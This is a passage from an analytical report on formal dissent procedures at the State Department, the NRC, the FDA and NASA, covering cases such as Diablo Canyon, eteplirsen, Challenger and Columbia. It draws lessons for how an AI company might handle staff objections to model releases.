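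The Kabul cable also shows how hard it can be to assign blame fairly. Blinken told Congress in September 2021 that the cable had not predicted a collapse before the American departure, but had expressed concern about how long the Afghan forces would last afterwards. Critics treated it as proof that he had ignored a clear warning. At the time, nobody outside the government could check who was right. Readers who know that Kabul fell within weeks are likely to find the warning clearer than it seemed in July. A fair judgment would need the full text, the reply and some idea of how many other alarming messages officials received from Afghanistan that month.

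### What usage figures cannot show

Even a complete count of messages would reveal little about the channel's influence. An official who softens a plan after reading an objection has no reason to record why, and a manager may give way because a subordinate is about to write one. The count would miss both effects. Conversely, a policy may change soon after a message for unrelated reasons, as the travel ban did. The count also omits most disagreement, which Berndt and Holzer say takes place in ordinary memos and meetings.

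Historians could do better with the older files. More than 250 messages date from the channel's first three decades, and most are now past the 25-year limit. Historians could record what each author recommended and search the department's other papers for signs that anyone acted on it. They could then ask specialists who do not know the outcome whether the author or the department had the better argument. Berndt and Holzer call some early messages prescient, including ones on Zaire and the Soviet economy, but they do not count the messages whose authors proved wrong.

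## Written dissent at nuclear and drug regulators

Nuclear and drug regulators decide whether a technical product is safe enough to use, so their internal disputes resemble a dispute over an AI release more closely than a diplomat's objection to a war does. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also have channels for resolving these disputes, and the process must end in a reasoned ruling.

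### Objecting before the NRC decides

Under the NRC (2020) directive on non-concurrence, employees can object to a draft document if they wrote it, contributed to it, or have to review or sign it. They should first try to resolve the disagreement by talking. If that fails, the objector fills in a form giving her reasons, the likely effect on the agency's work, and an alternative. Her supervisor reads the form and may have to add comments. The official who rules on the objection is normally one level above the person who will sign the document. A coordinator agrees on a summary of the issues with the objector. If she has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator also explains what the agency did about the issues and why.

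The form then goes to everyone who has to sign the document. Those who have already signed can withdraw their agreement after reading the objector's reasons. Except in rare cases, the NRC can't issue the document until the evaluation is complete, and managers must not hold the objector responsible for the delay.

Successful objections are hard to see from outside. If the objector accepts the changes and signs, the final document shows no sign of the dispute, although the NRC keeps the form. An employee can also avoid the process by asking managers to take her name off the list of signatories. Her supervisor must tell the others why, but the NRC doesn't count this as a non-concurrence.

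Unresolved disagreements can reach the commissioners who head the agency. An NRC staff paper on reactor inspections mentioned a non-concurrence about the criteria inspectors use to decide which problems are too minor to pursue. The Commission approved changes to those criteria in March 2026 (Herrera, 2026, *Staff Requirements*).

### Objecting after the decision

An employee or contractor who disputes a position that the NRC has already adopted can file a differing professional opinion. The NRC (2023) directive set out the following steps, which the agency has since shortened:

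1. The objector describes the disputed position, her own view and what could happen if the NRC rejects it. She can nominate people for the review panel. The programme's manager has 10 business days to check that the case qualifies, and may spend another 10 trying to settle it informally.
2. A panel, normally of three people, examines the case. One member should come from the objector's list. The chair cannot be her supervisor, and as far as possible nobody who helped form the disputed position should serve. The panel has 75 business days to report.
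3. A senior manager, normally the head of the office that produced the disputed document, rules within another 30 business days. The reasons must be detailed enough for an independent reader to follow.
4. Employees, but not contractors, have 15 business days to appeal. The appeal goes to the NRC's most senior career official, or to the Commission if the office reports directly to it. The target for a final ruling is 77 business days.
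5. The objector can ask the NRC to publish the case file, with or without her name. Management decides what to release.

The panel is more independent than the manager who makes the ruling, but its report does not bind him, and he may be defending his own office's work. The Energy Department's rule is stricter. According to POGO, a manager there needs a senior official's approval to depart from a panel's recommendations.

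### Earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon

In 2008, scientists identified a fault just offshore from Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California. The plant's owner, Pacific Gas and Electric, later estimated that this fault and two others nearby could shake the site with a peak acceleration of 0.60 to 0.70 g, where 1 g is the acceleration of gravity. The plant's licence required it to withstand 0.40 g under one set of engineering assumptions. The company had shown that the plant could withstand 0.75 g from a larger fault, but under more lenient assumptions.

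Michael Peck, who had been the NRC's senior inspector at the plant, argued that the new estimates exceeded the 0.40 g requirement, so the owner had to show that the plant could meet them under the stricter assumptions. He thought the reactors should not run until the owner did so or the NRC amended the licence. The NRC held that the 0.75 g evaluation already covered the new faults.

Peck refused to concur with a related inspection report in 2012 and filed a differing professional opinion in July 2013. After a panel reviewed it, the head of the NRC's reactor office ruled against him in May 2014, and he appealed. The Associated Press reported his objection that August, and in September the agency's most senior career official rejected the appeal. The NRC then released the case file. The reactors kept running throughout the 14-month process.

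The published file showed that both sides worked from much the same estimates of shaking but disagreed about which requirement applied to those estimates, a narrower question than whether the plant was safe. Engineers can calculate the shaking, but what a licence requires is partly a legal question, and on that question the regulator was interpreting its own earlier decisions.

The fact that no earthquake has tested the plant since then is very weak evidence that the NRC was right. Suppose the NRC put the annual chance of a damaging earthquake at 1 in 10,000. Twelve years without one would have a probability of about 99.9% if that estimate was right and about 98.8% if the true chance was 1 in 1,000. An AI company that overrules a warning about a rare catastrophe would learn just as little from a year without one.

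### How often objections succeed

Staff rarely use either process. NRC (2014) counted 28 differing professional opinions since 2004 and 24 rulings, but did not report how many of the rulings supported the objector. POGO found that between 2010 and 2018 staff filed an average of almost 15 non-concurrences and just over three differing professional opinions a year. By 2026 the two processes together had about ten cases a year or fewer.

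As at the State Department, fewer cases could mean that staff are afraid to file or that they are settling disputes informally. For this reason, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, concluded that the number of filings does not measure how well the processes work. The officials Harrison interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the processes even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing.

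Some objections lead to changes in policy or procedure. POGO describes an employee who filed an objection about reactor fuel. Managers first rejected it, but after his appeal in 2019 the NRC clarified its policies and changed some of its procedures. POGO says such results are not uncommon. Counting this case as either upheld or rejected would leave out most of what happened, so even a published success rate would need careful reading.

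Panels have also sided both with staff who thought the NRC was too lenient and with staff who thought it was too strict. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*, one panel agreed that the NRC had wrongly dismissed safety concerns about the Columbia plant in Washington State. Another, with different members, agreed that it had penalised the Cooper plant in Nebraska for things that broke no rule. Panels only advise managers, so these findings don't show how the managers ruled. An AI company's channel should likewise accept both kinds of objection, including complaints that a safety restriction is pointless.

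### Trust and retaliation

The NRC has surveyed its staff about these processes more often than most agencies have. The table combines results from the NRC's 2014 announcement with others POGO collected.

| Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|
| Staff across the agency (published 2014) | 15% would be unwilling to file a differing professional opinion; 18% worried that filing could affect their career, and 46% were unsure |
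| Nine people who had filed one and still worked at the NRC (published 2014) | All nine said managers had heard their views; seven said the process had added value to the decision |
| Users of the non-concurrence process (2013) | 75% said it had led to a worse performance rating |
| Staff across the agency (2015) | 20% did not believe they could raise concerns without fear of retaliation |
| People who had filed a differing professional opinion (2016) | 100% reported some negative consequence |

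The most striking figures are the least reliable. The nine satisfied objectors were among 12 who had stayed at the agency, and the survey missed anyone who had left unhappy. The 100% figure may represent only a handful of people. The NRC blacked out the response rates for a survey of objectors when it released its retaliation study in *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018), because it had surveyed so few people. The agency-wide surveys are better evidence about fear, but not about how often retaliation occurs.

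The NRC's reprisal study concluded that fear of reprisal may stop staff from speaking up, but that the data did not conclusively show a "chilled work environment". In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) concluded that they did. The NRC's current definition of a chilling effect supports his conclusion, because it requires only a reasonable perception that managers are suppressing or discouraging objections, or will punish them. It is harder to establish whether the fears were reasonable, but some senior managers gave staff grounds for them. Troy Pruett, a manager who had filed an objection himself, wrote in 2017 that executives had called differing professional opinions "nuclear bombs".

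Staff also had reason to doubt that the inspector general would protect them. In 2012, NRC engineer Lawrence Criscione sent Congress a report about a reactor that he thought could flood if a dam failed. The inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for possible prosecution, but the prosecutor declined the case. Because Criscione went to Congress rather than filing a differing professional opinion, his case is weak evidence about that programme, but colleagues could still take it as a warning. According to POGO, the NRC acknowledged in its own study that staff might not trust an inspector general who could pass their complaint back to the managers it concerned.

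A panel that reviewed the programme for NRC (2002) recommended an appeal stage and steps to reduce fear of retaliation. The appeal stage now exists, but the fear persisted more than a decade later. Congress later required the NRC to report on its response to the 2018 study, and the agency did so. By 2023 the agency had a formal procedure for retaliation complaints, run by its human resources office. POGO warns that such offices may not seem neutral to staff if they helped make the decisions in dispute.

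### Faster rulings since 2026

A slow ruling on a formal objection may come too late to affect the decision. Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC’s Decision Making*, describes what happened after a backup generator exploded at a reactor at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The licence let the reactor run for ten days without it. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC agreed, and staff objected formally. A ruling that met the later target of 135 business days, or about six months, would have come long after the 62 days were over and could only have affected how the NRC handled the next request.

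The NRC shortened its deadlines in March 2026. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), it now aims to finish non-concurrences in 11 to 15 business days, compared with the 59 they used to take, and differing professional opinions in 11 to 21. Staff first rank each objection by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with the issue. The people who handle a case work on nothing else until they finish. Two trial cases, both non-concurrences, took an average of 7.5 days.

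Some of the pressure for speed came from outside the NRC. In the 2024 ADVANCE Act, Congress told the agency to keep any delay from objections in proportion to their importance for safety. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced reactors, made similar recommendations. Mike King, who runs the NRC's operations, says the changes won't make reviews less thorough. Two trials are too few to establish that, especially since neither involved a differing professional opinion. Panels reviewing those opinions used to have 75 days for their stage alone, and the 2023 directive warned against a "schedule-driven process".

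Ranking objections first could also settle a dispute before anyone has examined it. Peck and the NRC disagreed about whether the new earthquake estimates mattered under the licence. If the person ranking objections had shared the agency's view, Peck's would have received less attention because of the judgement he was challenging. An AI company that ranks objections first could reduce this risk by having someone outside the release team rank them and by letting the objector contest the ranking.

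Even so, the faster process suits AI releases much better. A company could wait three weeks for a ruling on a serious objection, but it is unlikely to wait six months.

### The FDA and eteplirsen

Staff at the FDA's drug centre can take a scientific disagreement up the chain of command to the centre's director, and a panel can then review it. POGO reports that urgent cases can go straight to a panel if the centre's ombudsman, an official who handles disputes, agrees. According to Harrison, a decision-maker who departs from a recommendation must write a memo explaining why.

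In 2016 this system had to deal with a dispute over eteplirsen in which the centre's director was on one side. The drug is meant to help some patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease in boys, produce dystrophin, a protein that their muscles lack. Its maker, Sarepta, relied mainly on a trial with only 12 boys. In later muscle samples from another 12, the average dystrophin level rose from 0.16% to 0.44% of normal after 48 weeks.

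The FDA can grant accelerated approval when a biological change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients, and then require another trial to confirm that benefit. The centre's reviewers thought the rise in dystrophin was too small. Janet Woodcock, the centre's director, thought it was enough and decided to approve the drug. Ellis Unger, who headed the office responsible for the review, appealed her decision in July.

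The appeal went to an agency-wide board. Its chair, acting chief scientist Luciana Borio, agreed with Unger that the evidence was inadequate. FDA commissioner Robert Califf deferred to Woodcock's judgement, and the agency approved eteplirsen in September. It published the main memos from both sides.

Those memos showed that the two sides mostly accepted the same measurements. Unger thought approval would give families false hope and weaken the standards for other drugs. He called eteplirsen "a scientifically elegant placebo". Woodcock gave more weight to the chance of helping patients who had almost no alternatives.

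Publication let insurers and others consider the reviewers' reasons as well as the approval when making their own decisions. Eteplirsen cost about $300,000 a year for a typical patient, and some insurers restricted or refused coverage. The drug stayed on the market, and eight years later Sarepta had still not finished the trial meant to confirm that it works. It is therefore unclear who was right about the drug, but the delay supports the reviewers' worry that the evidence would be hard to improve after approval.

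The formal ruling may also have spread the blame. Woodcock could say the commissioner had reviewed her decision, and Califf could say he had respected the judgement of the responsible official. In the delegation experiments described earlier, people mostly punished whoever made the final choice, but it is less clear who made it here.

### Aducanumab

In March 2019, Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because an early analysis suggested that both would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, but the other showed no benefit. The FDA's clinical reviewers found the positive trial persuasive, but the agency's statisticians disagreed in writing.

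The FDA included both views in the papers for a meeting of its outside advisers in November 2020. Ten advisers voted that the positive trial could not serve as the main evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain. The FDA still granted accelerated approval in June 2021, because the drug removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The advisers had not voted on whether amyloid removal could be a basis for approval. Three of them resigned after the decision.

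The FDA approved the drug despite the statisticians' written objection, but the objection was available to everyone who had to decide what to do next. In 2022, Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, limited coverage largely to patients in clinical trials. Congressional investigators also criticised how the FDA had handled the application. Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling the drug.

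The drug's commercial failure doesn't prove that the statisticians were right. Biogen attributed its decision to business priorities and abandoned the trial that might have settled the question. In 2023, the FDA gave full approval to a related drug, lecanemab, after a trial found that it removed amyloid and modestly slowed decline. The officials who approved aducanumab may therefore have had a reasonable idea about amyloid but weak evidence for this drug.

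The FDA publishes review files for drugs it approves, but has released much less about drugs it rejects. The public record therefore contains more staff objections to approvals than to rejections. In July 2025, the FDA published more than 200 of its letters rejecting or delaying applications. These letters explain the agency's position to the company, but they don't normally show whether staff disagreed.

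### Whether a duty to rule makes a difference

The reactor fuel case is the clearest sign that a dissent process with a ruling and an appeal can achieve more than one that only provides a reply. Managers had considered the objection and rejected it, which at the State Department would probably have ended the matter. At the NRC, the employee could appeal to someone more senior and explain what he thought was wrong with the managers' reasons, and the agency changed its procedures.

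In the eteplirsen case, the two sides disagreed mainly about how cautious to be, so a ruling could do little more than make the decision-maker state a position. That statement is useful to others only if they can read it. An AI company could tell business customers and regulators about unresolved objections to a model, much as insurers learned of objections from the FDA's files. The aducanumab case suggests that disclosure can be useful even without a formal ruling on the objection.

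These cases can't show how much difference the duty to rule makes. The well-known ones involve unusually determined objectors and contentious decisions. The NRC also differs from the State Department in the kinds of questions it handles, its managers' expertise and how much it publishes, and any of these differences could explain better results. The share of objections that panels uphold also wouldn't measure how reliable staff warnings are in general, because people who are less sure of their case, or more afraid, may never file.

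The NRC could learn more by having its panels also review a random sample of undisputed decisions, without telling them which decisions had drawn objections. If the panels found nearly as many mistakes in the undisputed decisions as in the disputed ones, objections would be a poor guide to where the problems are. If they found far fewer, that would be good evidence that staff know when to object.

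## Objections to NASA flight decisions

NASA has to settle many disputes before a launch date, and some within hours. Its present procedure for doing so grew out of the losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, which killed 14 people. Engineers had raised concerns before both accidents.

### The memos about Challenger's seals

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center supervised the work. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, the second as a backup for the first.

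According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, engineers had criticised the booster joint in writing for more than eight years before the launch. A 1977 test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly instead of tightening it. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, reported that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He then wrote two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. Investigators found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

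On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged an O-ring seal. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to touch the seals. As more flights came back with damage, managers calculated how much erosion a seal could survive and accepted anything below that. The worst leakage of soot came in January 1985, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol wrote in its 18-page analysis for the next flight that cold made leakage more likely. By the time the analysis reached NASA's top-level review, it was a one-page chart that listed the risk as acceptable and left out temperature.

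On a flight that April, one primary seal never worked and gas damaged the backup. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal requirement to address the problem before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. The officials above him who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

In July 1985, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned the company's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure in another joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". He asked for a team to work on the seals, and Lund announced one three weeks later. In October, another engineer, Robert Ebeling, opened a report to his manager, Allan McDonald, with the word "HELP!" and complained that the company was holding the team back. Neither engineer asked NASA to stop flying in these documents. Ebeling came to believe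 that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When the commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he answered, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

In December, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-standing problems. McDonald requested closure of the O-ring problem, although he noted that a full solution was some way off. Mulloy testified that he had rejected the request, but that staff had marked the problem closed by mistake. As a result, the constraint did not come up as an open issue in the readiness review for Challenger's flight.

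### The night before the launch

The forecast for launch time on 28 January was about 26°F (−3°C). Thiokol's engineers alerted McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site in Florida, and he helped arrange a teleconference between the site, Marshall and Thiokol's plant in Utah. Testimony to the Rogers Commission describes the call in detail.

The engineers argued that cold rubber would seal more slowly, perhaps too slowly for the backup seal to work. Lund recommended not launching below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. People on the call pointed out that soot had also leaked past a seal at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the 53°F flight had leaked much more, but he could not quantify his concern. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against it. Mulloy objected that Thiokol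 was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against launch until they felt nobody was listening. A senior vice-president, Jerald Mason, then said that managers had to decide, and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and the other three managers switched to recommending launch.

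Lund later explained that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove the boosters were ready to fly. That night he found himself trying to prove that they would fail, and he couldn't. In the earlier worked example, an executive should delay a release once the chance of a defect passes 20%, but Thiokol's engineers had to show that the chance of failure was closer to 100%.

When the call resumed, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly testified that he had done all he could and that managers had a right to decide. McDonald had argued for a delay during the break, and after the call he told the NASA managers beside him that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry.

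McDonald also refused to sign the recommendation, as he recalled in Chapman University's *Engineer who tried to stop Challenger launch donates papers to Chapman* (2016). This caused no delay, because Joseph Kilminster, a Thiokol vice-president, signed it in Utah and faxed it to NASA. Mulloy testified that he did not know anyone had asked McDonald to sign, and that Kilminster normally signed such papers. A refusal to sign has little force if someone else can sign instead and the document does not mention the refusal.

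The fax then helped keep the dispute from reaching higher-level officials. At 5 a.m., Mulloy told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the two sides had resolved it. Lucas testified that he did not pass this on because he had seen the signed recommendation to launch. That recommendation was the only document from that night to reach a senior official. Four senior officials, including the launch director and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, said they had not known about Thiokol's objection.

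### A stronger argument in the same data

The engineers could have made a much better case with data they already had. In the discussions that night, managers compared the temperatures of flights with damaged seals, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. They left out the flights without damage. The Rogers Commission included them:

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring damage | Flights without damage |
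|---|---|---|
| 63°F (17°C) or below | 4 | 0 |
| 66°F (19°C) or above | 3 | 17 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would be about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose where to divide the flights after seeing the results, but the pattern is still far more persuasive than Boisjoly's comparison of two flights. An independent analyst with a day to examine the objection might well have found it. This is one advantage of a channel that investigates objections as well as delivering them.

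### Two explanations of the Challenger decision

The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA's top officials would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director testified that he would have waited until the temperature reached 53°F. But officials gave this testimony only weeks after seven people had died, when few would have said anything else.

The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) put less weight on poor communication than the Rogers Commission had. It blamed years of bad technical decisions by top managers at NASA and Thiokol, who had plenty of information about the joints. NASA headquarters had received a detailed briefing on the joints in August 1985, and nobody suggested grounding the fleet. The committee also found that NASA's internal communications circulated too much information with too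 little indication of what was important.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* that the launch was a disastrous mistake, not misconduct. She attributes managers' failure to act to what she calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people find a reason to tolerate a result that breaks their original standard, then judge the next result by the new standard. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept applying fixes and the shuttle kept coming back, so the damage came to seem acceptable. Vaughan adds in the ASA Culture Section's *Four Questions for Diane Vaughan* (2018) that pressure to keep flying and the engineers' professional training reinforced this belief.

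The two accounts overlap, since the commission also criticised NASA for accepting growing damage, a practice that one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared to Russian roulette. But the accounts suggest different remedies. If the main problem was that the warning stopped at Marshall, a direct way to reach NASA's top managers might have saved the crew. Those managers might have dismissed the warning too, however, if managers throughout NASA had come to see the damage as normal.

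A direct route to senior officials would probably have helped on the night before the Challenger launch. Even Hardy, who strongly disagreed with Thiokol, would not have launched against its advice, so senior officials would have had trouble ignoring an open dispute. A direct route would probably have helped less in 1985, when headquarters heard about the O-ring damage but was also assured that flying was safe.

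### What the record did after the accident

The memos had far more effect after the accident than before it. Mulloy told the commission that everyone had known about the O-ring concerns and that the readiness review papers showed it. Investigators checked a stack of those papers several inches thick and found no mention of the problem. They could establish from the memos and testimony who had warned whom, and NASA had the joint redesigned before flying again.

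Boisjoly and McDonald suffered professionally even though their objections were on record. Letters of Note's *The result would be a catastrophe* (2009) reports that after Boisjoly gave the commission his July memo, colleagues shunned him and he had to leave Thiokol. He later received an award for scientific freedom and responsibility. McDonald exposed what The Salt Lake Tribune (2021) describes as an attempt by officials to cover up his dissent. Thiokol demoted him, and it took an act of Congress to get his job back. He then worked on the redesign.

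McDonald's remark about a board of inquiry is a rare case of someone explicitly reminding decision-makers that they might have to answer for a launch, but it did not change their minds. They may have felt less exposed to blame because Hardy had asked Thiokol to put its new recommendation in writing, so the contractor's approval would be on record for any inquiry.

### Columbia and the missing images

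The space shuttle Columbia took off on 16 January 2003. After 82 seconds, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and punched a hole in the left wing (Harwood, 2006, *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes*). When Columbia returned on 1 February, hot gas entered the hole and destroyed the shuttle, killing the crew of seven. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights without disaster, and NASA had come to regard the damage mainly as a maintenance problem.

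The Columbia Accident Investigation Board identified three requests made during the flight for images of the wing. On the second day, the head of the group studying the launch films asked for pictures from military satellites or telescopes. On the sixth day, a manager at a shuttle contractor made a similar request. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer who helped lead the team assessing the foam strike, sent the third request to his engineering manager that same day. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues who required the images. Nobody claimed a formal requirement, and she ended the effort without consulting Rocha's team.

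Rocha then wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". In it, he pointed out that NASA used safety posters to tell staff to speak up if something was not safe. He printed the email and showed it to a colleague but never sent it. He told investigators that he did not want to go over his superiors' heads.

The board found several reasons why the engineers' concern never became a formal objection. The engineers had requested images through their own managers instead of the mission's official route, so senior managers focused on who was asking and whether they had followed procedure. Managers wanted proof that the images were necessary, which the engineers could hardly provide without seeing the wing. Safety staff did little to press the matter. When a manager reported the team's analysis to Ham's group, he passed on the reassuring conclusion but little of the uncertainty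 behind it. The board noted that engineers had again had to prove that a flight was unsafe.

The images might have saved the crew. NASA later estimated for the board that another shuttle could have attempted a rescue, with great difficulty, if managers had discovered the damage early enough. The engineers were asking only for a check, which would have been a small burden compared with what was at stake. NASA had created a reporting channel after Challenger, but it did not help an engineer who was unwilling to go around his managers.

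### Technical authority and formal dissent

The board recommended that NASA give control of technical requirements, and of any exceptions to them, to engineers with no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA responded with technical authority, which gives certain engineers, safety officers and medical officers a chain of command separate from their project's. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes how this works at NASA's Goddard centre, where a project's lead systems engineer sets and enforces technical standards on behalf of the engineering managers, and the project manager does not control that chain's funding. The technical authority and project chains both end with the NASA Administrator, who is also responsible for schedules and budgets.

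People with technical authority guide objectors through NASA's dissent procedure, which the agency called "Dissenting Opinion" until 2020 and now calls "Formal Dissent". NASA's training course *Dissenting Opinion Process* (2007) gives team members three choices about a decision: agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and ask for a higher-level ruling.

An objector who asks for a ruling writes a memo with the other side that defines the dispute, lists the facts they agree on, and gives each side's position and reasons. The memo goes to the next level of management, and the level above that is notified. The manager's ruling goes into the project record. A dissatisfied objector can appeal level by level, up to the Administrator. In urgent cases, both sides can present their arguments orally.

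The joint memo addresses one of the failures before the Challenger accident, when each layer of management shortened the warning about cold. A manager cannot easily turn an objection into a reassuring one-page chart if the person who raised it has to approve the text. But the procedure is less independent than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, because the objection goes to successive managers rather than a panel. A project manager who goes ahead before the ruling only has to inform higher levels, though NASA's safety chief can suspend work in extreme cases.

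Fear of making a fuss could still stop someone like Rocha. The 2007 course warns that a dissenting opinion "is a big deal!" and is not for people who merely prefer another option. Hyde and colleagues use "churn" to describe disputes that continue without anyone filing a formal dissent, or after a ruling from a level the objector had accepted as high enough. Calling these disputes churn encourages people to use the procedure and then move on, which helps a project reach a decision. It could also make engineers reluctant to mention doubts they are not yet ready to defend formally.

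### Two no-go votes in 2006

STS-121, the second shuttle flight after Columbia, tested the new arrangements. The concern was again foam, this time on the ice-frost ramps, which covered metal fittings on the outside of the fuel tank. NASA's engineers rated the danger "probable/catastrophic", a formally unacceptable risk.

Bergin's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* reports that a safety panel at Marshall disputed the analysis by the tank's builder, Lockheed Martin. Lockheed set its limit for a piece of foam at 0.08 pounds, based on what its manufacturing process could achieve. The panel thought the limit for a safe flight was nearer 0.004 pounds. Marshall's engineers expected four pieces to come off during the launch and calculated that a piece could weigh more than 0.2 pounds.

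At the flight readiness review in June 2006, safety chief Bryan O'Connor and chief engineer Chris Scolese both declared themselves "no-go" in handwritten notes on the certificate that senior officials sign before a launch. They added that they did not object to NASA going ahead, because the danger was to the shuttle and not to its crew. If foam damaged the shuttle, the astronauts could wait on the International Space Station for rescue.

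O'Connor told Harwood that under the normal rules he would have had to take his dissent to another meeting. But Administrator Michael Griffin, who would have heard any appeal, was already at the review and had accepted the risk. Griffin wanted to finish the space station before the shuttle retired in 2010. He said he would not want to continue the shuttle programme after another major accident.

The dissent did not stop the flight, but it made the agency's highest official responsible for the decision and the reasons for it. In 1986, his counterparts had not known there was a dispute. The arrangement also made clear that the crew's safety depended partly on being able to rescue them. O'Connor acknowledged that the rescue shuttle would have had the same ramps, which was a weakness in the plan.

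The two handwritten statements could also have served to shift blame. After an accident, O'Connor and Scolese could have pointed to their "no-go", and Griffin could have pointed to their agreement to proceed. But O'Connor and Scolese showed little sign of this motive. Both explained their positions to reporters before the launch, and Griffin made clear that the decision was his.

Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely, but this doesn't show that the objectors were wrong, because one success was very likely even if the engineers' rating was correct. The rating referred to the chance of a catastrophe over about 100 flights. If "probable" meant a 50% chance over that many flights, the risk would be about 0.7% on any one flight and about 11% over the 17 or so flights NASA still planned.

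### Starliner's empty return

In June 2024, Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the space station on a test flight of up to 14 days. Several thrusters failed as the capsule approached the station. Boeing argued that it could still bring the crew home, but after weeks of tests and debate NASA decided to return it empty. It landed safely that September, and the astronauts came back on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

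Starliner's safe landing suggests that the astronauts would probably have survived aboard it. That doesn't make NASA's decision a mistake, since its engineers could not be sure how the thrusters would behave and the astronauts had another way home.

In February 2026, NASA published a 311-page report on its investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. The new Administrator, Jared Isaacman, told reporters that the most troubling failure was in "decision-making and leadership", not in the hardware, according to Scientific American. Republic World's *'Technical Difficulties Apparent'* (2026) says that investigators described breakdowns in communication and unprofessional conduct. NASA reached a cautious decision despite these problems, so the decision is poor evidence that staff found it easy to disagree.

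The investigation also drew attention to NASA's earlier decision to launch a crew on Starliner, which had run into trouble on its uncrewed flights in 2019 and 2022. Boeing built the capsule, but NASA "accepted it and launched two astronauts to space", according to a NASA statement quoted in The Journal of Space Commerce's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. An objection would have been more useful before that launch than when the crew was in orbit.

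### The Artemis II heat shield

Pieces of the heat shield broke off NASA's Orion capsule as it returned from Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022. Engineers found that gas trapped in the shield material had cracked it. In December 2024, NASA decided to use the same kind of shield on Artemis II, with four astronauts on board, but to change the return path so that the capsule would spend less time in the damaging conditions.

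In January 2026, Danny Olivas and Charles Camarda, two former astronauts who had doubts about the heat shield, questioned the engineers for more than three hours at Isaacman's invitation. Berger (2026), one of two reporters present, describes the meeting in *Is Orion's heat shield really safe?*. The engineers presented tests of what would happen if large parts of the shield came off. They concluded that the structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive. Olivas, who had recently said he would be reluctant to fly on Orion, changed his mind, but Camarda did not.

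Olivas and Camarda had raised a similar technical problem. Olivas wanted to know why pieces of the heat shield had come off early in the return. Camarda (2026), in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns*, argues that 40–45% of the medium and large pieces came off during the first period of heating, so changing the later part of the flight path would do little. He also says that NASA's software could indicate where a crack might start but not whether it would grow or break off a piece.

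Camarda complains that NASA gave him one day to read the documents and did not let him present his own case. He alleges that engineers filed a dissenting opinion when the programme replaced Apollo's honeycomb heat shield with solid blocks, and that its leaders dismissed it. He also alleges that the head of a later review team told members that their report could not include dissenting opinions. Camarda is a long-standing critic, and NASA had refused his offer to form an outside team. If engineers did object to the solid blocks, the damage on Artemis I partly vindicated them. NASA officials now say they would design the shield differently.

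Isaacman said at the start of the meeting that he had already accepted the decision to fly. Camarda could learn more about NASA's reasoning and challenge it, but he had little chance of changing the outcome. The meeting still persuaded one expert, and Berger reports that even Camarda thanked NASA's leaders for hearing him. A meeting in 2024, before the formal decision, would have better tested whether the leaders were willing to reconsider.

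The crew landed safely in April 2026. One good outcome is only weak evidence about who was right, as with the earthquake risk at Diablo Canyon. Engineers can learn far more by comparing the damage to the recovered shield with each side's predictions.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Boisjoly's memo is famous because Challenger was lost. People who study dissent mainly through disasters repeat the mistake managers made when they looked only at the flights with O-ring damage.

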